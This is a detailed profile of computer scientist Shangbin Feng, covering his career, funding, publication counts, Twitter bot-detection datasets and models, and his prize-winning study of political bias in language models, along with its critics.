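# Shangbin Feng: career, research and publication record

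## Who is Shangbin Feng, and what does his public record show?

Shangbin Feng is a computer scientist who studies language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He is a PhD student at the University of Washington in Seattle, where Yulia Tsvetkov advises him. A 2023 study of political bias in language models won him a best-paper prize and some press coverage. Since then he has worked increasingly on ways to make several separately trained models work together or merge into one system, which he calls model collaboration.

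Feng is a PhD student, not a professor. His short biography on NVIDIA's research site, *Shangbin Feng*, gives this status, as does an article on his 2026 fellowship from the Allen School, the University of Washington's school of computer science. *Compositional RL*, an October 2026 paper by Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, is the newest source and still lists him at Washington. None of the three mentions a thesis defence or a new post.

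The dates of his education come from his CV, which he last updated on 16 July 2024 (Feng, 2024). He did a bachelor's degree in computer science and technology at Xi'an Jiaotong University in China from September 2018 to July 2022. He founded a student research lab there and won a university prize for his undergraduate dissertation. He started the PhD at Washington in September 2022 and received a master's degree there partway through, in March 2024.

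The CV predates his second major paper prize and all three of his fellowships, so anything later has to come from other sources. It also predates a change in his stated research interests. In July 2024 he listed "understanding and expanding the knowledge abilities of LLMs" first. His 2025 website lists model collaboration first instead, and his other two interests (language technology for social questions, and networks) are unchanged.

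### Some basic concepts

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. It assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, adds a likely one and repeats the process. This lets it write paragraphs and answer questions. Researchers call a large one an LLM. The model's predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Even a model that is small by current standards has several billion weights.

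In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, a model learns from general text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, and it costs much less. For *Model Swarms* (2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, each on a different set of instructions and answers. This gave them ten models with different strengths. University groups can rarely afford to pretrain a large model, but they can fine-tune small ones, and much of Feng's work starts from models that others pretrained.

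A knowledge graph stores facts as points, which represent things, and labelled links, which represent the relations between them. For example, a link labelled "located in" can connect a point for Seattle to a point for the state of Washington. A program can follow these links from one fact to the next. Feng used knowledge graphs well before he turned to large language models. His early Washington papers also use them, some to train models on facts from a graph and others to test models on such facts.

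A benchmark is a fixed set of data and tasks that lets separate research groups compare their methods. Researchers have to keep the questions used for the final score out of the tuning, or the score is not very informative. In the single-task experiments of *Model Swarms*, Feng and colleagues by default drew 200 examples from each dataset to guide their search and a separate 1,000 to test the result.

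### Prizes, fellowships and funding

Unlike most scientists, computer scientists publish mainly at conferences. Anonymous reviewers assess each full paper, and the organisers accept a minority. Accepted papers appear in the conference's proceedings and count for hiring and prizes roughly as journal articles do in biology or economics. A leading conference for language research is the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and the three main ones for machine learning in general are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. ACL publishes some papers that narrowly miss the main programme in a companion volume called Findings. The machine-learning conferences select a few accepted papers for talks ("orals") or extra prominence ("spotlights").

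Two of Feng's papers have won prizes at ACL meetings. The 2023 paper was one of three best papers out of 4,864 submissions, according to his CV. According to his publication list, the 2024 paper also won a smaller prize, the question-answering track's Area Chair Award, which is given by the people who oversee reviewing in that subject.

| Date | Award | Given by | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Best Paper Award, ACL 2023 | Association for Computational Linguistics | Study of political bias in language models |
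| 2024 | Outstanding Paper Award and Area Chair Award, ACL 2024 | Association for Computational Linguistics | Paper on getting models to decline questions they probably cannot answer |
| 2024 class, reported February 2025 | IBM PhD Fellowship | IBM | Multi-LLM collaboration, the earlier name for model collaboration |
| 2025 | Graduate Research Fellowship | Jane Street, a trading firm | Multi-LLM collaboration |
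| December 2025, for 2026–27 | NVIDIA Graduate Fellowship, up to $60,000 | NVIDIA | Model collaboration |

Unlike ACL's paper prizes, which recognise finished work, the fellowships back a person and a research direction, and the companies that award them have interests of their own. NVIDIA describes its programme as support for outstanding work relevant to its technologies. It picked ten students worldwide for 2026–27, and each does a summer internship with the company before the fellowship year. *Compositional RL* has four authors, two of whom work at NVIDIA, so the paper may well have grown out of the internship. IBM also looks for research in its focus areas, according to the Allen School, and Jane Street's *Meet the 2025 Graduate Research Fellowship Award Recipients* presents Feng purely as a researcher on multi-LLM collaboration. By 2025, then, outside funders were backing him for this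 newer work, and hardly at all for the political-bias research that first got him noticed.

The CV also lists three research grants from companies, all in 2024. Google gave an unrestricted $30,000 under the heading "Teaching LLMs to say 'I don't know'". Another $30,000 came as credit for running OpenAI's models, with $20,000 from Microsoft Research and $10,000 from OpenAI, and can be spent only on the donors' own services. Such credits are common for academic groups that need access to commercial models.

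Feng's ties to large companies are in some tension with what he argues. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), by Feng, Wang and colleagues, opens with the complaint that a few private firms hold most of AI's power. Yet *Model Swarms* has twelve authors, eight of whom worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (2026), by Feng, Panaganti and colleagues, has four, two of whom work at a Tencent laboratory in Seattle. This doesn't undermine the results, but the case for AI built by many people has so far relied fairly heavily on money and colleagues from large companies.

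Feng also does a good deal of unpaid reviewing and editing for conferences. Between 2021 and 2024 he reviewed for NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, ACL and about ten other venues, some in computer vision, and NeurIPS 2022 named him a top reviewer. In 2024 he became an action editor for ACL Rolling Review, the shared system through which ACL's conferences handle submissions. An action editor recruits reviewers and weighs their reports, which is a fairly senior job for a second-year PhD student. In 2025 he was one of twelve editors of the proceedings of a workshop on knowledge in large AI models.

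### How many papers?

In October 2025, Shangbin Feng's entry in dblp, a standard computer science bibliography, listed 34 conference papers, 2 journal articles and 54 preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review).

Adding these up gives 90, which is far too many. Most researchers in the field post a preprint first and publish the same paper at a conference some months later, and dblp lists both. When one matches the entries by title and authors, 35 of the 54 preprints turn out to be versions of something in the other two lists. A few changed their names on the way, which makes them easy to miss: *CooK*, a preprint of May 2023, became *Knowledge Card* at ICLR 2024. That leaves 19 preprints with no published twin on dblp, and so 55 separate works. (One of the 55 is a single-page conference entry that looks like a short version of another, so 54 would be equally defensible.)

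The figure of 34 conference papers has the opposite problem. It is too low, by at least five. *Model Swarms* appeared at ICML 2025, and its first page carries the proceedings notice, but dblp still had it only as a preprint. The same goes for:

- a position paper on political neutrality in AI (ICML 2025)
- a paper on conflicts between what a model has learned and what a document tells it (COLM 2024, a newer conference devoted to language models)
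- a fact-checking tool (NAACL 2025, ACL's North American meeting)
- a method for spotting anomalies in networks (CIAC 2023)

ACL 2026 added five more conference papers. Shangbin Feng's author page in the ACL Anthology, the association's archive of its proceedings, lists three in the main programme and two in Findings. Four were already on dblp as preprints, one under a slightly different title, so the five papers raise the conference count but add only one new work. The total is now at least 44 conference papers, and probably somewhat higher, since 2026 has had other conferences.

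Feng also released four first-author preprints in 2026, all from Washington. Three are mentioned above. The fourth, *MoCo*, written with Bai and colleagues, presents a software library that lets researchers run 26 collaboration methods on the same data.

Author order roughly indicates how much of this work is Feng's own. In this field, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who supervised it. When two or more people shared the lead, they mark their names as equal contributors, and the order among them means little. Feng's publication list uses an equals sign for this. The most extreme case is *TwiBot-22*, a 2022 dataset for detecting automated Twitter accounts, with six of its 22 authors marked as equal.

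Feng is first author on 14 of the 34 conference papers on dblp and shares the lead on another nine, where his name comes second or third. Adding ten papers missing from dblp brings the totals to 17 as first author and 10 as a marked co-leader, or 27 of 44. Tsvetkov told the Allen School that Feng's peer-reviewed papers were "mostly first-author", which is true only if shared leads count. Forty-four is a lot of papers for someone in the fifth year of a PhD, but he wrote them with a large and changing group of people, and a raw count gives a prize-winning paper the same weight as one he joined as fifth author.

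Conferences ranked two other papers highly. *Knowledge Card* was an oral at ICLR 2024, which the CV puts in the top 1.2%, and a 2023 paper on whether language models can solve graph problems was a NeurIPS spotlight, in the top 3.4%.

### The people he writes with

The paper counts below come from dblp's October 2025 list, with multiple versions of the same work counted once. The years run from the first joint paper or preprint to the latest, including 2026. For six of the ten people, the institution comes from *MoCo* or another 2026 paper. Luo, Wan, Liu and Balachandran are shown with their institutions at the time of the joint work.

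| Collaborator | Institution | Years | Joint works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yulia Tsvetkov | University of Washington | 2022–2026 | 35 |
| Minnan Luo | Xi'an Jiaotong University | 2021–2025 | 20 |
| Zhaoxuan Tan | University of Notre Dame | 2021–2026 | 18 |
| Vidhisha Balachandran | Carnegie Mellon University | 2023–2025 | 11 |
| Herun Wan | Xi'an Jiaotong University | 2021–2025 | 10 |
| Heng Wang | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | 2022–2026 | 8 |
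| Yike Wang | University of Washington | 2023–2026 | 8 |
| Weijia Shi | University of Washington | 2023–2026 | 8 |
| Yuhan Liu | Xi'an Jiaotong University | 2022–2024 | 6 |
| Yejin Choi | Stanford University | 2023–2026 | 6 |

Luo or Tsvetkov is a co-author on 51 of the 55 works, and both are on four of them. Luo was the senior author on most of the papers from Xi'an, and Tsvetkov has been the senior author on most of the papers since. The change was gradual. Feng's first paper with Tsvetkov went online in October 2022, a month after he arrived in Seattle, and he was still publishing with Luo in 2025.

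Two of the younger co-authors, Tan and Heng Wang, worked with Feng on *TwiBot-22* while he was in Xi'an. They have also moved to American universities, and both co-wrote *MoCo*. Shi and Yike Wang began working with Feng after he moved to Washington, and they appear on many of the papers about model collaboration and abstention (when a model declines to answer because it probably lacks the knowledge). Besides the two senior researchers, only Tan has more than a dozen joint works with Feng. Their collaboration began in 2021, when Feng was an undergraduate writing mostly about fake Twitter accounts.

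## What did he work on at Xi'an Jiaotong University?

Feng's undergraduate papers are mostly about finding social bots, which are social-media accounts run by software. He studied them on Twitter (now X), where some bots spread extremist propaganda or try to sway elections. According to an often-cited 2017 estimate, 9–15% of Twitter's active accounts were bots.

Early bots were easy to spot because they had nearly empty profiles and few friends. Later ones are harder to catch because their operators steal names and profile pictures from real people and hide a few malicious posts among many harmless ones, some of them copied. Most detectors relied on features of a single account, which operators can change if they know what those features are. For example, earlier researchers had found that bots post more than people do, but in *TwiBot-20*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) found that bots posted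 less than people among accounts from 2020. These bots seemed to post in bursts and then go quiet for long periods to avoid attention.

The network of who follows whom is harder to fake than a profile. An operator can rewrite a profile in minutes, but an account's followers depend on what other accounts do. A bot can follow any number of real people, but they have little reason to follow it back, so many of its followers may be other bots. Bots also work in groups whose members each look genuine alone, such as one that tried to influence the 2014 mayoral election in Rome. These links are extra evidence that an account is a bot, but not proof, since real people have bot followers too. In 2021, very few datasets included these links.

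### TwiBot-20 and SATAR

A bot detector learns from accounts labelled as bot or human. The largest public dataset before TwiBot-20 had 50,538 accounts, all active around the 2018 US midterm elections, so it could hardly show whether a detector worked outside politics. Most datasets also left out the accounts' posts, and almost none recorded follow links. Feng and his co-authors believed TwiBot-20 was the first to record these links, though their later work also credits a 2015 dataset with doing so.

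They collected TwiBot-20 between July and September 2020. They started with well-known accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sport, such as Nancy Pelosi's and Amazon's, and some ordinary users in the same communities. They then traced follow links up to three steps out from these accounts. This gave them 229,573 accounts, 33.5 million posts and 455,958 follow links.

Only 11,826 of the accounts have labels. Five paid crowdworkers judged each one, and the researchers accepted a verdict if at least four agreed. Otherwise, the researchers sent the account simple questions by direct message and settled the remaining cases themselves. They counted every Twitter-verified account as human.

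Existing detectors did much worse on the new data. Botometer, a public bot-checking service, was right about 96% of the accounts in a 2017 dataset but only 56% of those in TwiBot-20. Feng and colleagues attributed this to bots having evolved, which is plausible, but label errors may explain some of the drop. Crowdworkers qualified by getting just over 80% of the test questions right, so some of the labels are probably wrong, and a detector that classifies those accounts correctly is marked as wrong.

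Labelling accounts is expensive, so in *SATAR*, a 2021 paper, Feng, Wan and colleagues tried to learn from unlabelled ones. They first trained a model to predict from an account's posts, profile and neighbours whether its follower count was in the top 20%. Twitter provides follower counts, so this step needed no manual labelling. In the process, the model learned a representation of each account, which is a list of numbers that summarises it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on labelled bots.

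They chose follower counts partly because faking them costs money. The price, about $13–19 per 1,000 followers, is low for one account but adds up for a large group of bots. SATAR reached 84.1% accuracy on TwiBot-20, against 81.9% for the best earlier method. When the researchers kept the pretrained model fixed and trained only its last layer to spot bots, accuracy was 78.4%, so pretraining on follower counts was not enough on its own. SATAR also came first on two older datasets, by less than half a percentage point each time.

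### How BotRGCN uses the network

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *BotRGCN*, made the network central. Their detector is a graph neural network, a model that updates its description of each point in a network using the descriptions of the points around it. It works as follows:

1. Turn each account into a list of numbers, based on its posts, its self-description, counts such as followers and likes, and yes-or-no settings such as whether it has a default profile picture.
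2. For a given account, average the lists of the accounts it follows. Separately, average the lists of the accounts that follow it.
3. Multiply the account's own list and the two averages by three different tables of weights, and add up the results. This is the account's new list.
4. Do the same for every account, then repeat. After two rounds, each list also carries information from accounts two links away.
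5. Convert the final list into a probability that the account is a bot.

Steps 2 and 3 make up the update rule:

$$a_i^{\text{new}} = W_{\text{self}}\,a_i + W_{\text{following}}\,\frac{1}{|F_i|}\sum_{j \in F_i} a_j + W_{\text{follower}}\,\frac{1}{|G_i|}\sum_{k \in G_i} a_k$$

Here $a_i$ is the list for account $i$ before the round, and $a_i^{\text{new}}$ is its list afterwards. $F_i$ is the set of accounts that $i$ follows, $G_i$ is the set of accounts that follow $i$, and $|F_i|$ and $|G_i|$ are their sizes. Each $W$ is a table of weights.

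Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that each list is just one number, from 0 (looks human) to 1 (looks like a bot). An account with a convincing stolen profile starts at 0.2. It follows two accounts, at 0.9 and 0.7, which average 0.8. Three accounts follow it, at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, which average 0.9. Let the weights be 0.5 for the account itself, 0.2 for "following" and 0.6 for "follower". Its new value is

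$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.80.$$

A second account has the same profile and follows the same two accounts, but its followers look human and average 0.1. After one round, its score is $0.10 + 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.32$, far from the first account's, though the two differ only in who follows them. With these invented weights, suspicious followers count for more than suspicious accounts that one follows. The real model learns such differences from data, which it couldn't do if it treated all links alike. In a follow-up, *Heterogeneity-aware Twitter Bot Detection with Relational Graph Transformers* (2021), Feng's group found that using both kinds of link worked better than any reduced version of the network.

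BotRGCN had the highest accuracy of the ten detectors in its paper. The table compares it with six of the others and also gives accuracy on the 2017 dataset where available.

| Detector | 2017 dataset | TwiBot-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Botometer | 96.0% | 55.8% |
| An earlier graph neural network | no follow links | 68.1% |
| Posts only | 96.7% | 71.3% |
| Posts and profile | 98.0% | 81.7% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 81.9% |
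| SATAR | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| BotRGCN | no follow links | 84.6% |

The lead over SATAR is half a percentage point. The test set is a tenth of the labelled accounts, or about 1,180, so that lead is about six accounts and could easily be luck.

When Feng and colleagues removed one type of input at a time, the yes-or-no settings mattered most. One of these is whether Twitter has verified the account, and TwiBot-20 counts all verified accounts as human. Some of BotRGCN's score may therefore come from relearning this labelling rule, which would not help it catch bots.

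### TwiBot-22

*TwiBot-22*, a 2022 paper by Feng, Tan and colleagues, provided a better test of the network's value. All but one of its 22 authors list Xi'an Jiaotong University as an affiliation. Feng lists both Xi'an and Washington, with a Washington email address.

TwiBot-22 has exactly a million accounts and 88 million posts. It adds hashtags and user-made lists to the accounts, posts and follow links covered by TwiBot-20, and has 14 kinds of link in all. The researchers started from the NeurIPS conference's account and deliberately picked varied neighbours at each step, including some with very many followers and some with very few.

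A million accounts were too many to label by hand, so five bot-detection experts each judged the same 1,000 accounts, chosen at random. The researchers trained seven classifiers on 800 of these, wrote eight simple rules (such as looking for spam keywords), and combined their results using a program called Snorkel. A final classifier, trained on Snorkel's output, labelled all the accounts, 14% of them as bots. Its labels matched the experts' on 90.5% of the 200 accounts held back for testing.

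Feng and colleagues contrast that figure with an 80% standard for TwiBot-20, and *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) repeats the difference as a 10.5% gain in label accuracy. The two figures aren't comparable, because 80% was the pass mark for crowdworkers, not the accuracy of the finished labels. The newer labels are probably still better, since experts in a separate check agreed with them more often than with the old ones.

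The most useful part of the paper may be its comparison of detectors. The researchers reimplemented 35 of them and ran each on up to nine datasets, normally five times. The five most accurate detectors on TwiBot-20 all used the network, as did the top four on TwiBot-22. BotRGCN came first on TwiBot-22 with 79.7% accuracy. Its more elaborate successor from the follow-up paper was more accurate on TwiBot-20 (86.6% to 85.8%) but less accurate on TwiBot-22 (76.5%). Six detectors, including SATAR, needed too much computing power to run on TwiBot-22.

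Detectors that use the network could be better for other reasons, so the researchers also removed the part that handles links from six of them. Accuracy fell in ten of twelve comparisons. On TwiBot-22, BotRGCN's accuracy dropped from 79.7% to 75.4%, and its F1 score, which measures how well it catches bots without flagging people, dropped from 57.5 to 41.2. F1 is more informative than accuracy here because a detector that flags no one still gets every human account right. These results are fairly good evidence that links help, and much better evidence than a six-account lead.

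BotRGCN's first place deserves more caution because four of the seven classifiers used to produce the labels encode accounts the way BotRGCN does, and one of those is the same type of graph neural network. The labels may therefore be biased towards BotRGCN's mistakes. Even with this possible advantage, its F1 score was only 57.5.

### News articles and politicians

Feng also used graph neural networks to detect the political perspective of news articles. A reader who knows that the politicians an article criticises are all Republicans can guess its perspective even if the wording is neutral, but a model that has only the text may miss it.

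Feng, Chen and colleagues (2021) supplied the missing background in *KGAP* with a knowledge graph of US politics containing 1,071 entities and 10,703 facts. They took the facts from Wikipedia and from scorecards that rate members of Congress, published by the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, and Heritage Action, a conservative campaign group. They then turned each article into a network that links every paragraph to its neighbours and to the people and institutions it mentions, and used a graph neural network to classify the article.

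KGAP links a paragraph only to what it mentions, but the relevant background may be several facts away. For instance, an article about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump is easier to understand if you know that they belonged to opposing parties and ran against each other. *KCD* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2022) therefore generates random chains of facts, starting from each person or institution in a paragraph, and is trained to give more weight to chains that fit the text. It also uses clues from the writing, such as sentiment, tense and whether a paragraph quotes someone.

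On 10,385 articles labelled left, centre or right, KCD reached 87.4% accuracy, compared with 85.5% without the chains, so the chains seem to help. The gain over KGAP is less clear. Zhang and colleagues compared KCD with a version of KGAP that scored 86.0%, because its network design matched theirs, but a simpler version in the KGAP paper scored 87.0%.

In *PAR*, Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) modelled politicians instead of articles. They represented each politician by social context (party, home state and offices held) and by expert knowledge from the same two sets of scorecards. In training, they pushed directly linked politicians towards similar representations and treated liberal and conservative scores as opposites. PAR predicted votes in Congress with 90.33% accuracy, only slightly above an earlier method's 90.22%. It helped more with news, where adding its representations to KGAP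 raised accuracy on a set of 645 articles from 89.6% to 91.3%.

All three papers assume that one can place a text or a politician on a left–right scale. Feng's later prize-winning study did something similar with language models.

### The LUD Lab

Much of this work came out of the LUD Lab, which Feng says he founded and directed in 2021 and 2022. In the acknowledgements of *TwiBot-22*, he and his co-authors thank the lab's members for making their "bot detection research series possible" and say that Zhaoxuan Tan is succeeding him as director.

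The lab was probably a group of undergraduates working with Minnan Luo, his senior co-author at Xi'an. Feng's CV links to a site whose address combines "luo", "undergrad" and the university's initials. Neither the CV nor the acknowledgements explain what LUD stands for.

### Bot detection since then

Feng continued to work on bot detection after moving to Washington, but at a slower pace. *BotPercent* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2023) estimates the share of bots in a whole community instead of classifying accounts one by one. Adding up the results of ordinary detectors gives biased totals, because detectors based on posts or profiles tended to count too few bots and those based on the network too many. BotPercent corrects the probabilities from all three types, so that about 70% of the accounts given a 70% chance of being bots are bots, and then combines them. It estimated that bots accounted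 for 8–14% of the interactions with Elon Musk's poll on whether to let Donald Trump back on Twitter, though nobody knows the true figure. For *What Does the Bot Say?* (2024), Feng and five co-authors fine-tuned large language models on 1,000 labelled examples and beat earlier detectors by up to 9.1%. Language models can also make detectors less effective by helping bots disguise themselves.

By 2025 researchers were comparing detectors built on transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and TwiBot-22 was still in use. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* describes the dataset as nearly five times the size of the next largest. But Feng's group released it in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, so its bots mostly had to copy posts or follow scripts. A bot in 2026 can write its own posts and hold a conversation, so a good score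 on TwiBot-22 is only weak evidence that a detector would catch one.

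## What did his study of political bias in language models find?

Feng's first paper with Tsvetkov, *KALM* (2022), was still much like his work in Xi'an. In it, Feng, Tan and colleagues used knowledge graphs to help a model read long documents. Everyone on the paper except Feng and Tsvetkov was at Xi'an Jiaotong. KALM adds short descriptions of the people and institutions that a paragraph mentions, links paragraphs that mention the same ones, and brings in related facts up to two links away in the graph. The tasks were also similar to those in his earlier work, covering the political perspective of news articles, votes in Congress and misinformation. On one set of news articles, KALM reached 91.5% accuracy, against 89.9% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On another, the gain was only 0.1 points.

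Tsvetkov's group studies language models and the social side of language, such as the biases that models learn from text and their poor ability to infer what people believe and intend. She also shared a smaller prize at ACL 2023 for a method that helps models track what each character in a story believes, according to the Allen School's *Can AI take a joke?* (2023).

Feng won his best-paper prize at that meeting for work with Chan Young Park of Carnegie Mellon, Yuhan Liu of Xi'an Jiaotong and Tsvetkov. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) traces political opinions from the training text into the model, and then into the decisions people use the model to make. Much of the earlier research had tested models on artificial, openly prejudiced sentences, which are fairly easy to filter out. Feng, Park and Tsvetkov (2023) explain in a summary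 for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that they wanted to study ordinary political argument, which one can't simply delete.

### Placing models on a political map

Feng and his colleagues measured the models' political leanings with the political compass test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". People answer on a four-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives an economic score, from left to right, and a social score, from liberal to conservative. Both scores run from −10 to 10.

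Feng and his co-authors gave the test to 14 models, including Google's BERT, Meta's RoBERTa and LLaMA, and OpenAI's GPT-2, ChatGPT and GPT-4. BERT and RoBERTa fill in missing words and can't hold a conversation, so the researchers put each statement into a prompt that ended "I ___ with this statement". They took the ten most likely words for the blank and compared the total probability of words like "agree" and "support" with that of words like "disagree" and "oppose". They counted a difference of more than 0.3 as a strong opinion.

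The other models wrote free replies, and a separate program called a stance detector judged whether each reply agreed with the statement. Three graduate students checked 110 replies and found a clear stance in 80 of them. The detector judged 97% of those 80 correctly. It tended to be less confident about the unclear replies, so the researchers discarded any reply it judged with confidence below 0.9.

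The models fell in all four quarters of the political map. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the most left-wing and socially liberal, and LLaMA was the most right-wing and authoritarian. BERT and its relatives were generally more socially conservative than the GPT models. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because early models learned largely from books and later ones from the web, where text tends to be more liberal, but they didn't test the idea. Scores were much further from the centre on social questions (2.97 points on average) than on economic ones (0.87).

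### Training on partisan text

Finished models differ in size, design and data at the same time, so comparing them can't show where a political leaning comes from. The study instead continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on six collections of text, one from news sites and one from Reddit for each of left, centre and right. The Reddit collections had roughly 800,000 to 950,000 posts each. Before training, the researchers ran a filter to remove hate speech.

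The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest shift came from training RoBERTa on left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved its social score from 2.97 to −3.03, or six points on a 20-point scale. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news changed it by 0.64. News had the larger effect on the economic score, changing it by 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit.

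The researchers also split the text at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. In most cases, models trained on the later text ended up further from the centre than those trained on the earlier text, which fits with US politics having become more polarised. They then tried to make an extremely partisan model by training RoBERTa for longer and on more data. The model stayed far from the ends of the scale, though they warn that someone else might succeed.

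### Hate speech and misinformation

To test whether the political leanings measured by the questionnaire affected practical tasks, Feng and his co-authors fine-tuned RoBERTa and four partisan versions of it to detect hate speech and misinformation. They used the same examples and settings for all five models, so the models differed only in their earlier training on partisan text.

Overall performance changed little. On misinformation, the original RoBERTa scored 88.8%, the version trained on left-leaning news 88.6%, and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts 86.0%. The hate-speech results show more interesting differences when broken down by target. The table gives percentage scores for six of the ten groups.

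| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

The models trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and those trained on right-leaning text were better at detecting it against white people. For hate speech against men, the right-leaning news model did best and the right-leaning Reddit model did worst, which only partly supports Feng and colleagues' claim that right-leaning models were better there too. Most of the gaps are one or two points.

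In misinformation detection, models were stricter with sources from the opposite political side. For example, the dataset labels a claim by Bernie Sanders about water bills in Flint, Michigan, as false. Both left-trained models accepted it and both right-trained models flagged it. The results were reversed for a passage about Trump's claims of record crime. The original RoBERTa classified both correctly. The figures for individual news outlets may rest on very few texts, however. One model's score of 96.30% for *National Review* matches 26 correct answers out of 27.

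The researchers also left the models they had trained on centrist text out of this last comparison. A model trained on non-political Reddit posts would have helped to show how much of the right-leaning Reddit model's poor performance came from politics and how much from Reddit.

### What they concluded, and how the press reported it

Feng and his co-authors concluded that no language model can be entirely free of social bias. Removing political opinions from the training text would amount to censorship, and leaving them in makes the tools unfair to someone. One of their two proposals is to choose extra training text that suits the task, such as using text from communities critical of white supremacy to build a detector of white supremacist hate speech.

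The other is to combine models with different leanings, which they call a partisan ensemble. It scored 90.9% on misinformation, against 88.6% for the best single partisan model, and it also did better on hate speech. Combining models often helps whatever their politics, and the paper compares the ensemble only with single models, so it isn't clear that political variety caused the improvement. Feng's later *Modular Pluralism* also uses several models to counter the one-sidedness of a single model.

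MIT Technology Review covered the study at length, and mostly carefully, in *AI language models are rife with different political biases* (7 August 2023). OpenAI had described political biases in its chatbot as "bugs, not features", and Park told the magazine that no model could be entirely free of them. The article wrongly describes the extra training as making left-leaning models more left-leaning and right-leaning ones more right-leaning. Both models received both left- and right-leaning text, and RoBERTa's biggest move was from the conservative half of the social scale to the liberal half.

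The magazine also asked two outside researchers about the study. Ruibo Liu of DeepMind pointed out that the training experiments used models that were already old and small in 2023. Soroush Vosoughi of Dartmouth College thought the study showed that cleaning the data isn't enough to remove bias, but he warned that models make things up, so their answers may not reflect anything stable inside them.

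De Vynck's (2023) *Washington Post* story of 16 August, *ChatGPT leans liberal*, led with a different study, from the University of East Anglia, which had found that ChatGPT favoured the Democrats in the US, Labour in the UK and Lula in Brazil. This story also quoted Vosoughi, and Dartmouth's *Research shows ChatGPT leans toward liberalism* (2023) repeats his comment that the web is unlikely to be "perfectly neutral".

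### Can a questionnaire measure a model's politics?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sharply criticized the East Anglia study, and part of their criticism seems to apply to Feng's. In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (2023), they asked ChatGPT for its opinion on 62 political statements. When running on GPT-4, it declined to give one for 52 of them. They also discussed an unnamed paper on 14 models, evidently Feng's, which had discarded replies when the stance detector was unsure. If ChatGPT mostly declined to answer, this filter could have hidden the refusals, and ChatGPT's place on the map might rest on a handful of replies. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the problem was unlikely to affect most of the other models, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

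The fullest criticism came a year later in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* by Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024). They found 12 papers that had given language models the political compass test, ten of which forced the models to pick one of its four answers. Real users rarely ask chatbots survey questions, let alone forbid them to be neutral. When the researchers stopped requiring a choice, even the most compliant of their ten models gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the statements, and several gave no usable answers at all.

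Small changes to the question's wording also moved GPT-3.5 from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic scale and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social one, a bigger difference than the test's makers found between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Röttger and colleagues also had models write about the statements in settings such as a blog post, and 19 of GPT-3.5's 62 answers changed from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing.

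Feng's study avoids some of this. Of the 12 papers, it was one of two that let models reply freely and one of two that checked whether rewording changed the results. Feng and his coauthors called the opinions of the models they checked "moderately stable". But they still turned each reply into a position on a statement someone else had written, so the map describes little more than how models respond to these 62 prompts. I would put little weight on the exact coordinates.

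The training experiments are more reliable, because they compare a model with itself under the same test. A six-point move is larger than any shift Röttger's group got from rewording, but the average shifts of 0.6 to 1.6 points are not, so they could partly be noise. This comparison is rough, though, because RoBERTa took a different, fill-in-the-blank test. The criticism doesn't apply to the results on hate speech and misinformation, which come from checking decisions against labelled examples. In those results, "left" and "right" refer to the training text, not to a questionnaire score.

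Researchers still use the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent basis for large comparisons, and cites evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. Other researchers have looked for alternatives. One study, covered in PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, had models describe political figures and then rate how favourable the descriptions were.

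### Newer models

By 2025, the 2023 spread of scores across all four quarters had largely disappeared, at least among commercial chatbots. *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) describes a consistent liberal orientation in most of them.

In a 2025 position paper, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel, Feng and nine colleagues tested how often models take a side by putting 150 political questions to several of them in 20 different wordings. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its replies. Llama 3.3 took a side without acknowledging it in 8.1%, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 20.8%. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-4o labelled the replies, including its own, and a small human check found only 75% agreement. Companies have since replaced all of these models.

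### Do partisan chatbots change people's minds?

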